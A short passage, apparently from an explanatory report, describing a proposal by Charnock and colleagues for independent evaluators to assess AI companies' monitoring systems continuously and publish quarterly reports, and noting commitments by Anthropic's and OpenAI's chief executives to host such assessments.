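Monitoring systems change often, so a favourable assessment can soon become outdated. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators have continuous access, carry out targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes, and publish detailed reports at least every three months. The company could redact sensitive information, but the evaluators would keep editorial control and state whether any redactions affected their conclusions. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting such assessments, and Anthropic's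 chief executive has committed to an ongoing arrangement.
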